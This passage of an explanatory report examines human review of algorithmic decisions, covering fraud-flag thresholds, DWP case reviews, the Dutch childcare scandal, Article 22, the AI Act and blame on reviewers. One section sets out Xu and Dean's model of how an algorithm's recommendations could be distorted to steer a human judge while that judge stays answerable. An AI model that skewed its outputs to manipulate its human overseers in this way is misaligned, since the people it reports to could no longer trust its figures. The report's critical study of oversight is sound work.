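Wrong flags rise from 800 to 1,750, and the share of flags that are right falls from one in five to one in eight. The extra 1,000 flags are even less accurate, with 19 honest people flagged for every fraudster.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the office values the two results. If B is the benefit of flagging a fraudulent claim and C is the harm of flagging an honest one, flagging a claim is worthwhile when its probability of fraud is above

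C / (B + C)

An office that considers catching one fraud worth four wrong flags should set the threshold at 20 per cent. To justify a threshold of 5 per cent, it would have to consider catching one fraud worth 19 wrong flags.

Reviewers can correct only part of the effect. If their error rates stay the same, so that they refuse three in eight of the honest claims they see and clear 15 per cent of the fraudulent ones, they will stop about 43 more frauds and refuse about 356 more honest people. The office's mistakes will rise from 430 to about 744.

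DWP has expanded a real review programme far more than this. Its Targeted Case Review checks whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct, and DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the results for the first three years.

| Year | Claims reviewed | Claims found incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
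| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |

The number of people whose review found nothing wrong rose from about 16,500 to 736,000 a year. DWP does not explain why the share of incorrect claims fell. The share may have fallen because DWP moved on to less risky claims, as the invented office did, but DWP also changed its staff and methods in those years. The figures also do not measure fraud, because an "incorrect" claim may be one that DWP was underpaying.

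### Who makes these choices

The people who make these choices may not realise that they are making decisions about claimants. In the invented office, an analyst might leave the threshold at 50 per cent because that is the software's default, which treats a missed fraud and a wrong flag as equally bad. A finance director might set a savings target that requires more flags. A personnel manager who hires enough reviewers for 1,000 claims in practice also sets the threshold, since nobody will review the rest. All three can do their jobs well without anyone asking how many honest people the office should be willing to flag to catch one fraudster.

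DWP aimed to have 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025 and to save £13.6 billion through its case reviews by March 2030. These are ordinary targets for a department, but together they largely determine how many people it reviews.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, distinguish the person who builds a predictive model from the person who decides how to use it. The two often work in separate departments or even separate companies. The modeller usually aims for accuracy, while the decision-maker has other goals, such as profit. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the whole system, because a prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it. They hold the decision-maker responsible for the decisions, and the modeller responsible for making a sound prediction and giving the decision-maker the information needed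 to use it fairly.

The wording on the reviewer's screen is another of these choices. If the invented office labels every flagged claim "high risk", the label covers both claims with a 50 per cent chance of fraud and claims with a 12.5 per cent chance. When the office lowers the threshold, the label also covers claims with a 5 per cent chance. A reviewer who has learned that one flag in five is right will then be too suspicious unless someone tells her about the change. Designers may also fail to foresee how people will read a label. Virginia's judges, for example, seem to have read the lack of a tick as a warning.

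### An algorithm designed to steer the judge

A designer who knows how a reviewer reacts to scores could also adjust the scores to get a particular decision. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out mathematically how far this could go. They call the human decision-maker a "judge", whatever their job. In their model, recommendations and decisions are numbers from 0 to 1, and higher numbers are better for the person being judged.

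In one of their examples, a loan manager underestimates high probabilities. If the algorithm reports a chance n that an applicant will repay, he acts as if the chance were

√n / (√n + √(1 − n))

When the true chance is 0.8 and the algorithm reports 0.8, he decides as if it were 0.67, which is too cautious for the bank. If the algorithm reports 0.94 instead, he decides as if it were 0.8, as the bank wants. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women, and the designer wants a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman. The algorithm therefore recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman.

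Xu and Dean define full control over a case as follows. Let x be all the facts the algorithm has, x′ the facts the judge takes into account, f(x) the decision the designer considers ideal, and g(n, x′) the decision the judge makes after seeing recommendation n. The algorithm has full control of the judge in that case if there is some n for which

g(n, x′) = f(x)

An algorithm has full control over a judge if, in every case, the designer's ideal decision lies within the range of decisions that some recommendation could get the judge to make. This condition always holds if recommendations can move the judge's decision anywhere from 0 to 1. It can also hold for a less flexible judge. For example, a judge who gives only harsh sentences for murder is fully controllable in murder cases if the designer also wants only harsh sentences.

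Control fails when the designer wants a decision the judge will not make. For example, if a judge never goes above 0.6 for a certain kind of defendant, no recommendation will produce a decision of 0.8. But a judge who ignores the algorithm and always makes the ideal decision counts as fully controlled, because the ideal decision follows every recommendation. Like the agreement rate, the definition does not separate influence from agreement.

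A designer who wants to steer a judge must first learn how the judge responds. Xu and Dean prove that records of past decisions can be enough to learn this, even if all the recommendations in them were honest. In their main example, the records must include two people who look the same to the judge but received different recommendations, and must vary enough in the other facts the judge uses. Many institutions probably have such records already.

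The judge may notice, however. Suppose a generous loan officer doubles the odds in favour of every applicant, and a particular applicant has an even chance of repaying. Xu and Dean's equations then produce this sequence:

| Step | Algorithm recommends | Loan officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is honest | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The designer lowers the recommendation | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The officer works this out and compensates | 0.33 | 0.67 |
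| The designer lowers it again | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The officer compensates again | 0.20 | 0.67 |

If this continues, the algorithm eventually recommends almost 0 for nearly everybody, and its recommendations carry hardly any information.

If both sides instead anticipate each other from the start, the algorithm can communicate only a range that contains the true value. Xu and Dean adapt this result from a 1982 paper on "cheap talk" by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In the simplest version of the 1982 model, where every true value is equally likely, suppose the judge always wants a decision 0.1 higher than the designer does. The most informative message possible is then whether the value is above or below 0.7. If the two differ by 0.25 or more, the recommendations convey nothing. (One sentence in Xu and Dean's paper implies that greater disagreement permits more ranges, but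 this is a slip, which their next sentence contradicts.)

The model assumes that the algorithm always knows the ideal decision and that the judge has no information the algorithm lacks. Both assumptions favour the designer. Xu and Dean present their results as the limits of what is possible and do not show that anyone has built such a system. They point out that it could be used to correct a manager's prejudice as well as to manipulate an honest manager.

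Their concern is "accountability laundering", in which designers get the decisions they want while the judge remains answerable for them. An institution would find this hard to detect with the usual measures. The loan manager who sees 0.94 and decides on 0.8 has made exactly the decision the designer chose for him, but he seems to have used his own judgement to correct an optimistic algorithm, and he would probably say he had.

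### When another company owns the algorithm

An institution that buys an algorithm may know as little about how it works as the public does, and may be unable to change it. DWP says that no outside company was involved in its advances model, so it can examine the model and retrain it whenever performance falls. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department keeps many details from the public, having withheld 17 fields of the official transparency record on the grounds that the information could help fraudsters.

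Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS, which compared pupils' test results with predicted ones, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A federal court noted in 2017 that SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the district or the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It could not simply correct one teacher's score, because a new calculation might change everyone else's. Its managers had formal authority over dismissals but no way to find out whether a score was wrong.

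Suppliers have a reasonable interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a published method. A contract can protect that interest and still let the buyer, or an auditor bound to confidentiality, test the algorithm on the buyer's own cases. To discover that four flags in five are wrong, the invented office would need the scores, its own records of what happened to the claims, and the right to use both for testing, but not the source code. It would also need notice of updates. Otherwise, if the supplier changed the model and the same threshold produced 1,400 flags instead of 1,000, the reviewers would see a longer queue without knowing why.

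A model can also get worse without anyone altering it, because the people it scores have changed. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, Covid-19 changed the mix of patients and the model began to produce false alerts, so the hospital switched it off. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021 that, even before the pandemic, the model had missed two thirds of the hospital's sepsis cases while producing alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

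The hospital could switch the model off because its doctors and nurses still knew how to look for sepsis. The invented office would find this harder. Without the algorithm, it would need ten times as many hours to give every claim a full review, or some other way of choosing 1,000 claims. If it has dismissed the staff who used to do this, it cannot in practice stop using the algorithm, even though it has the right to. An institution may also contract out its human review. Staff of TP, the outsourcing company formerly called Teleperformance, carry out some of DWP's case reviews, so the department also depends on a contract for its human oversight.

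### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and later recovers any money parents were not entitled to. In 2013 it began using a model that scored applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The administration trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high.

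These reviewers were unlikely to notice what was wrong. An official who saw a high score for a Moroccan applicant could not tell whether the applicant's paperwork or nationality had raised it. The model also predicted incorrect applications, which include honest mistakes, but the administration treated many of the parents it investigated as fraudsters. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021.

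The rules also largely determined in advance what happened after an official found a mistake. Until October 2019, the administration and the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law as all or nothing. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and those who could not prove that they had paid the full share could lose the whole year's benefit. A mother who received €10,000 and could account for only €900 of her own €1,000 share might have to repay the full €10,000. An official with plenty of time and the complete file would have found the same €100 missing. The administration also refused normal repayment plans to parents it considered guilty of intent or gross negligence.

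The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many with debts they could not pay. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

The algorithm was only one of the causes. In some of the worst cases, officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used it, without needing a score. A fairer model would not have helped those parents, and it would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place for everyone else. Some people inside the administration understood what it was doing. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had treated one such group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

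### A live test in Britain

DWP is testing a model to help choose which Universal Credit claims go to Targeted Case Review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026), the department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

The test is the latest change in how DWP selects claims. According to DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), a paper for one of its boards, the first 37 reviewers began with claims picked at random. From that June they also tested claims picked by the risk rules of the department's intelligence service. The random reviews should be useful now because they give some indication of how many incorrect claims DWP would find without any selection method.

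Outsiders know little about how the selection works. DWP left only one sentence visible in one part of an impact assessment for the reviews, and a discussion on a forum for welfare rights advisers uses it as its title: *'There will always be a human intervention'*. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures. It was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model does refer requests to staff because of their risk of fraud, but the reply may still be accurate if DWP does not count a check on an advance, or a case review, as a fraud investigation.

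The assurance that staff make all the decisions does not cover the selection of cases for review, which has its own consequences. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that people under review have to send in documents with little explanation of why. A reviewer can confirm that a claim is correct, but she cannot undo the weeks of worry or help an underpaid claimant whom the model never selects. If DWP trains the model mainly to find overpayments, a choice it makes before any review begins, the model will tend to miss underpaid claimants.

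### The case against predictive optimisation

Some researchers conclude that institutions should generally not make decisions in this way. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision on the prediction. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and argue that the systems fail on these terms, because of seven recurring flaws that are hard to fix with better technology:

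- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that correctly predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing might do better to send a reminder than to jail him.
- The outcome in the data is often a poor stand-in for the one that matters.
- The people the system scores differ from those in the training data.
- Nobody can predict some outcomes in people's lives accurately.
- The system may work worse for some groups than for others.
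- People have little opportunity to challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score, which makes the score less informative.

Wang and colleagues want the public to treat every such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws, though they do not call for a ban. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer. At present a claimant or campaign group usually has to show that a system is harmful, often without access to the data needed to do so.

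Like algorithms, people are bad at predicting the future, and they cannot always explain their decisions. Xu and Dean cite research finding that hot weather and a local sports team's recent defeat affected judges' decisions, and that doctors tested too many patients at low risk of a heart attack and too few at high risk. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm they overrode. An institution that gives up its algorithm and returns to decisions like these may judge people less accurately and no more fairly.

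*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which two of the same researchers helped to write, rejects this comparison. It argues that decisions about jobs, credit or benefits are usually made by bureaucracies with written rules, several people involved, reasons and a chance to object, rather than by individuals acting as they see fit. Institutions adopted these protections because individuals are biased and inconsistent, so those failings don't excuse an algorithm that lacks the protections. The argument is more persuasive about what institutions ought to provide than about what they do provide. Cigna's doctors and Poland's job counsellors worked in bureaucracies with formal rules, but few of the people they dealt with got a considered decision. The Dutch parents were given reasons and had access to appeals and courts, but for years these did not protect them.

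People also share only some of these flaws with models. A judge is no better than a model at predicting unforeseeable events, but a nurse can notice that a pandemic has changed her patients, and a caseworker can choose to help a family instead of predicting what it will do. A bad threshold affects everyone the office scores, whereas a harsh caseworker harms only the people assigned to her. But the office can correct a threshold in an afternoon once it knows about the problem, and it may never manage to correct the caseworker.

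An institution can also choose to check everyone instead of relying on an algorithm or an official's hunch. Before DWP had its advances model, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment where staff checked their circumstances. This was slow, but it did not single anyone out. DWP's permanent secretary told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. The permanent secretary also said that the department's other controls had prevented far more fraud. Trendall reports that DWP, when asked, did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

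## What the law accepts as human control

An institution's legal duties often depend on whether a human takes part in its decisions. If a law restricts only decisions a computer makes alone, the institution can avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer. Courts and regulators then have to decide how much that reviewer must do.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An institution can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

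In the invented benefits office, Article 22 would cover the 9,000 claims that nobody reviews, since awarding a benefit has a legal effect, just as refusing one does. The office would need a law allowing it to pay them automatically. Whether Article 22 also covers the 1,000 flagged claims depends on what the reviewers do.

Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let the office escape Article 22 by having someone sign each refusal unread. They wrote in their guidelines that an institution "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

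*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published for comment, turns these general requirements into questions for the people who design a review. Do reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and if not, can they get it? Can they correct the data? On what grounds may they reject the result? In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The regulator warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot take such facts into account.

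The draft also covers workload, training, automation bias and the order in which reviewers see information, all of which affect how well people review. But it is non-binding guidance, and the regulator stresses that it is not a checklist. It also does not settle whether an institution should use an algorithm for the decision at all.

### When the score is the decision

Bank staff can have full authority over loans and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this situation in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it described the method in general terms but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

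The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the agency would not have to explain a score when it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how the agency had worked it out. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

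After SCHUFA, a lender cannot rely only on having a loan officer involved, because the test is how much the score influenced the result. The Court did not explain how to measure that influence, and frequent agreement between staff and the score is weak evidence of it, as the Dane County trial showed. A lender whose staff refuse almost all low scorers could argue that the staff would have refused those applicants anyway. To check this, a court would need to know what the staff decide without the score.

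The Court had been more specific about the review itself in a 2022 ruling on airline passenger records, which EU governments search for signs of terrorism and serious crime. At least five out of six people the automated searches picked out had been false matches. The Court required staff to check each match individually against clear and objective criteria, and to give their own findings priority over the computer's. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) cite both rulings as evidence that the Court sees human intervention as a way to make automated decisions fairer.

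In September 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered an algorithm that the country's employment service had developed to estimate job seekers' prospects. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, lists the controls that counted against treating the decisions as solely automated. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely checking results, keeping records, discussing the outcome with the job seeker and offering an independent review. These precautions are sensible, but an employment service could take most of them and still correct very few errors. In Poland, for example, job counsellors met people face to face and could change any profile, but they rarely changed one.

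### Whether Article 22 has changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead.

The EU has not adopted this change, so the existing Article 22 still applies. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace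 Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the GDPR changes as proposals.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Brazil, Kenya and many other countries have passed or proposed laws similar to Article 22. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green examined 41 texts on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents, and sorted them by their main requirement.

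| Main requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions, or only restricted ones, by "solely" automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Canada's directive applies to federal agencies and sets stricter rules for systems likely to have a greater impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, an agency using a high-impact system had to include specific points for human intervention, and a human had to make the final decision. The directive also requires agencies to test their data for bias and monitor results, so the human is not the only safeguard. But an official who approved every recommendation without reading it would still be making the final decision.

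Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. A ban on solely automated decisions has no effect on most of the controversial systems in courts and child welfare, where a human already decides. Policies that rely on discretion depend on people using it well, but Green cites police in London who thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Policies that require meaningful input also depend on reviewers understanding the system and weighing all the relevant information. In several experiments, however, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persisted after training.

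His second criticism is that these policies give false reassurance about flawed systems. If people cannot catch an algorithm's errors, requiring them to oversee it only makes it look safer. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to justify those changes. He argues that if the court doubted COMPAS was good enough, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges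 to correct it.

Green similarly objects to guidance that treats reviewers' near-constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the algorithm is really making the decisions. He argues that an agency that expects to need many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Such guidance can also penalise good reviewers, since someone who corrects every error an accurate system makes will rarely override it.

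He would instead require agencies to justify their algorithms, and any human oversight of them, before using them.

The first criticism is too broad. It applies to the recruiters and lenders in the European experiment, but not to the child protection teams in Colorado, whose decisions improved when they had a score. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many errors, but his survey predates the Colorado trial.

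Human oversight may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy, such as accountability and empathy, which Corrêa and colleagues include among its aims. In their example, a teacher who learns that a failing pupil looks after siblings at home can allow more time for an assignment. They accept that reviewers may rely too much on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but think an extra safeguard is better than none. This answers the claim that oversight achieves nothing, but the second criticism still stands, because an agency can value empathy and wrongly assure the public that its staff catch the algorithm's mistakes.

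### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Newer laws respond to some of these criticisms by describing what a reviewer needs. The most detailed is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include many that help to decide on jobs, credit, public benefits or asylum. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

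| What the reviewer must be able to do | Example from a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | She knows that four flags in five are wrong, and notices when flags suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may stop checking after a run of correct flags |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 70 means a 70 per cent chance of fraud |
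| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | She can clear a flag |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the flagging after a faulty update |

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Checking separately is useful because people who share a task tend to put in less effort.

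Article 26 of the Act requires the institution that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Together, the two articles require much more than a person's presence, and they partly answer Green's complaint that policies demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely. But Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and awareness does not prevent the bias. A supplier might try to meet that duty with a warning on the screen. In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals passed on the algorithm's bias even when warned that it might lead them to discriminate.

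The Act also sets no minimum time for a review. Corrêa and colleagues criticise it for having no rules on how long oversight should last or how the organisation around the reviewer should work, and for how it divides duties between suppliers and users. A supplier could give an office clear instructions and a working override button, and the office could then allow reviewers five minutes per claim. The Act does not say that "necessary support" includes enough time, though a court might decide that it does.

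These duties do not yet apply to most of these systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament approved the regulation in its final vote in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*AI Act*, 2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A supplier that follows an official standard can presume that its system complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked for these standards in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated that month. So suppliers still have no official standard for what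 counts as effective human oversight.

### Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Ministers can also set by regulation which decisions count as solely automated, so a government could declare a weak form of review sufficient.

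The Act writes "meaningful" into the law but makes the word matter for fewer decisions. An institution can now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, if it offers safeguards such as a human review afterwards. The old restrictions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Shoosmiths points out that institutions used to have an incentive to involve a human to avoid Article 22, and that this incentive has gone for other data. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had helped to "decimate" people's protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reports. One advantage of the change is that institutions have less reason to employ a reviewer for show, though they also have less reason to employ one with real control over decisions.

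Some institutions do not know whether their decisions count in law as solely automated. The ICO, Britain's information regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about their use of automation in recruitment. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers had not realised this. They had less control than they thought, and may have failed to offer applicants safeguards that the law requires.

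Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a stricter standard in its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. As Crick describes it, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

Few existing reviews would meet this standard, since people who see a score first tend to stay close to it. DWP's checks on Universal Credit advances might do better than most, because the employee sees neither the score nor the fact that the model referred the case. But the committee's report, which called for an AI bill and a new regulator, is not law. The government had two months to respond, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

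### State rules in America

In the United States, rules on human review come mainly from the states. Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions, and defines it as review by trained people with the authority to alter the decision. The definition covers formal authority and some of the necessary competence, but does not specify what the reviewer has to look at.

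California's privacy regulations, adopted in 2025, are more demanding. From January 2027 they apply to businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business is outside these rules if a human is genuinely involved, which means that the person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision
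- analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business can therefore still avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, but the reviewer has to do some work. Any business can write these three conditions into a job description, so the regulator would probably need records of how long reviews take and which files reviewers open.

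California also has a law for health insurers, in force since January 2025. An algorithm may not deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Many states already required a doctor to review such denials when Cigna's doctors were signing them in batches. A review of 1.2 seconds is much harder to defend when the law also specifies what the doctor must consider.

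### Which rules a five-minute review would pass

The invented office's five-minute review shows how much these rules differ. Its reviewers are trained and can clear any flag, but they have time to read only the flag and the claim form, and they refuse 700 honest people. The table applies each rule's test to this review, assuming the rule covers the office.

| Rule | What it tests | Would the review pass? |
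|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2021 wording) | A human makes the final decision | Yes |
| *State v. Loomis* | The decision-maker has discretion and has seen warnings about the tool | Yes |
| Washington's facial recognition law | Reviewers have training and authority | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reviewers have understanding, awareness of bias, competence, authority and support | Possibly, if "support" does not include time |
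| Britain's 2025 Act | There is meaningful human involvement | Unclear |
| SCHUFA ruling | The decision does not draw strongly on the score | Probably not |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Reviewers have authority and competence, and consider all relevant data | No |
| California's privacy regulations | Reviewers analyse the output and other relevant information, and have authority | No |

Canada's rule on final decisions and *Loomis* test for little more than a person's presence and formal authority. Washington's law adds training. The EU guidelines and California's regulations test for some of the conditions of actual control, so a reviewer who never sees the payslips cannot satisfy them. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should distinguish degrees of human involvement. At present, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse may have the same legal status as one who can correct the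 data and ask for a new score.

None of these rules clearly requires reviewers to correct more errors than they introduce. If the office gave its staff 40 minutes and the complete file for each claim, but they chose which flags to clear no better than chance, the review could still satisfy every rule in the table.

Lawmakers have practical reasons to judge a review by its conditions instead of its results. An office needs to know before it starts whether its process is lawful, and a judge usually has only one person's case to decide. The quality of overrides can be assessed only over many cases, and some outcomes never become known. The AI Act may eventually go further, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A court could interpret that as requiring a supplier to have evidence that reviewers catch errors in practice.

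## Who is blamed and who can object

A reviewer whose work satisfies the law may still have very little control over the decision that carries her name. Outsiders who believe she decided freely will probably blame her if it is wrong, and the person she refused will complain to her. Neither sees the managers who chose the threshold and allowed five minutes per claim.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that when a human only appears to be in the loop, the people affected misunderstand what they are dealing with and lose a meaningful chance to contest the decision. Voters also cannot debate whether to automate a kind of decision if they don't know that it is already automated.

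### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but blaming this person protects the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed and cut the flow of emergency water, which made the damage much worse. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little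 practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. In both accidents it was easy to blame the last people to touch the controls.

A wrong decision about a benefit or a loan rarely attracts as much attention as a crash, so often nobody is blamed. Blame may also depend on whether the reviewer followed the score. Albright's work on Kentucky suggested that official advice protects judges from blame if they follow it, but not if they override it. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to agree with the score even when they doubt it.

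### Liable but not in control

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses "quasi-automation" for a system that is automatic except for a human who rubber-stamps its decisions. He examines self-driving cars, police searches at borders and social media moderation.

A driver whose car has been steering itself needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, according to research Wagner cites. Many accidents happen faster than that. He concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be held legally liable. Other researchers have proposed an "ethical knob", which would let drivers set how far the car should favour their own interests over other people's. Wagner accepts that this would bring drivers' influence closer to their liability, but points out that it would also leave them liable.

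The border searches are more like decisions about benefits or bail. A program analyses airline passengers' booking records, along with data from sources such as social media, and estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals. Police officers choose the probability above which they will check someone, which few reviewers can do, and in theory they can ignore any result. Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to do so. The EU's border agency has said that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that officers get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion. Police forces also use the searches to check and adjust the program, so an officer who skips one leaves a gap in the data.

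This evidence is fairly weak. The 12-second figure is for ordinary border checks, and Wagner's view that officers follow every lead comes partly from conversations with people who know the system, not from a count of searches. His legal argument is stronger. He observes that most rules apply either to decisions by machines or to decisions by people, so a rubber-stamped decision may not be covered by either kind. The SCHUFA ruling has since narrowed this gap in the EU.

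### Whether a reviewer who accepts the job accepts the blame

An employer might reply that the reviewer chose the job, is paid to check decisions, and can refuse to sign what she has not read. This argument is persuasive against the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches. They had the training to know what a medical review involves, and by signing they told patients that one had taken place.

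It is less persuasive as a reason to blame only the reviewer, because the reviewer's employer may have neglected its duties too. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but also that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to supervise its operators or keep them alert. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

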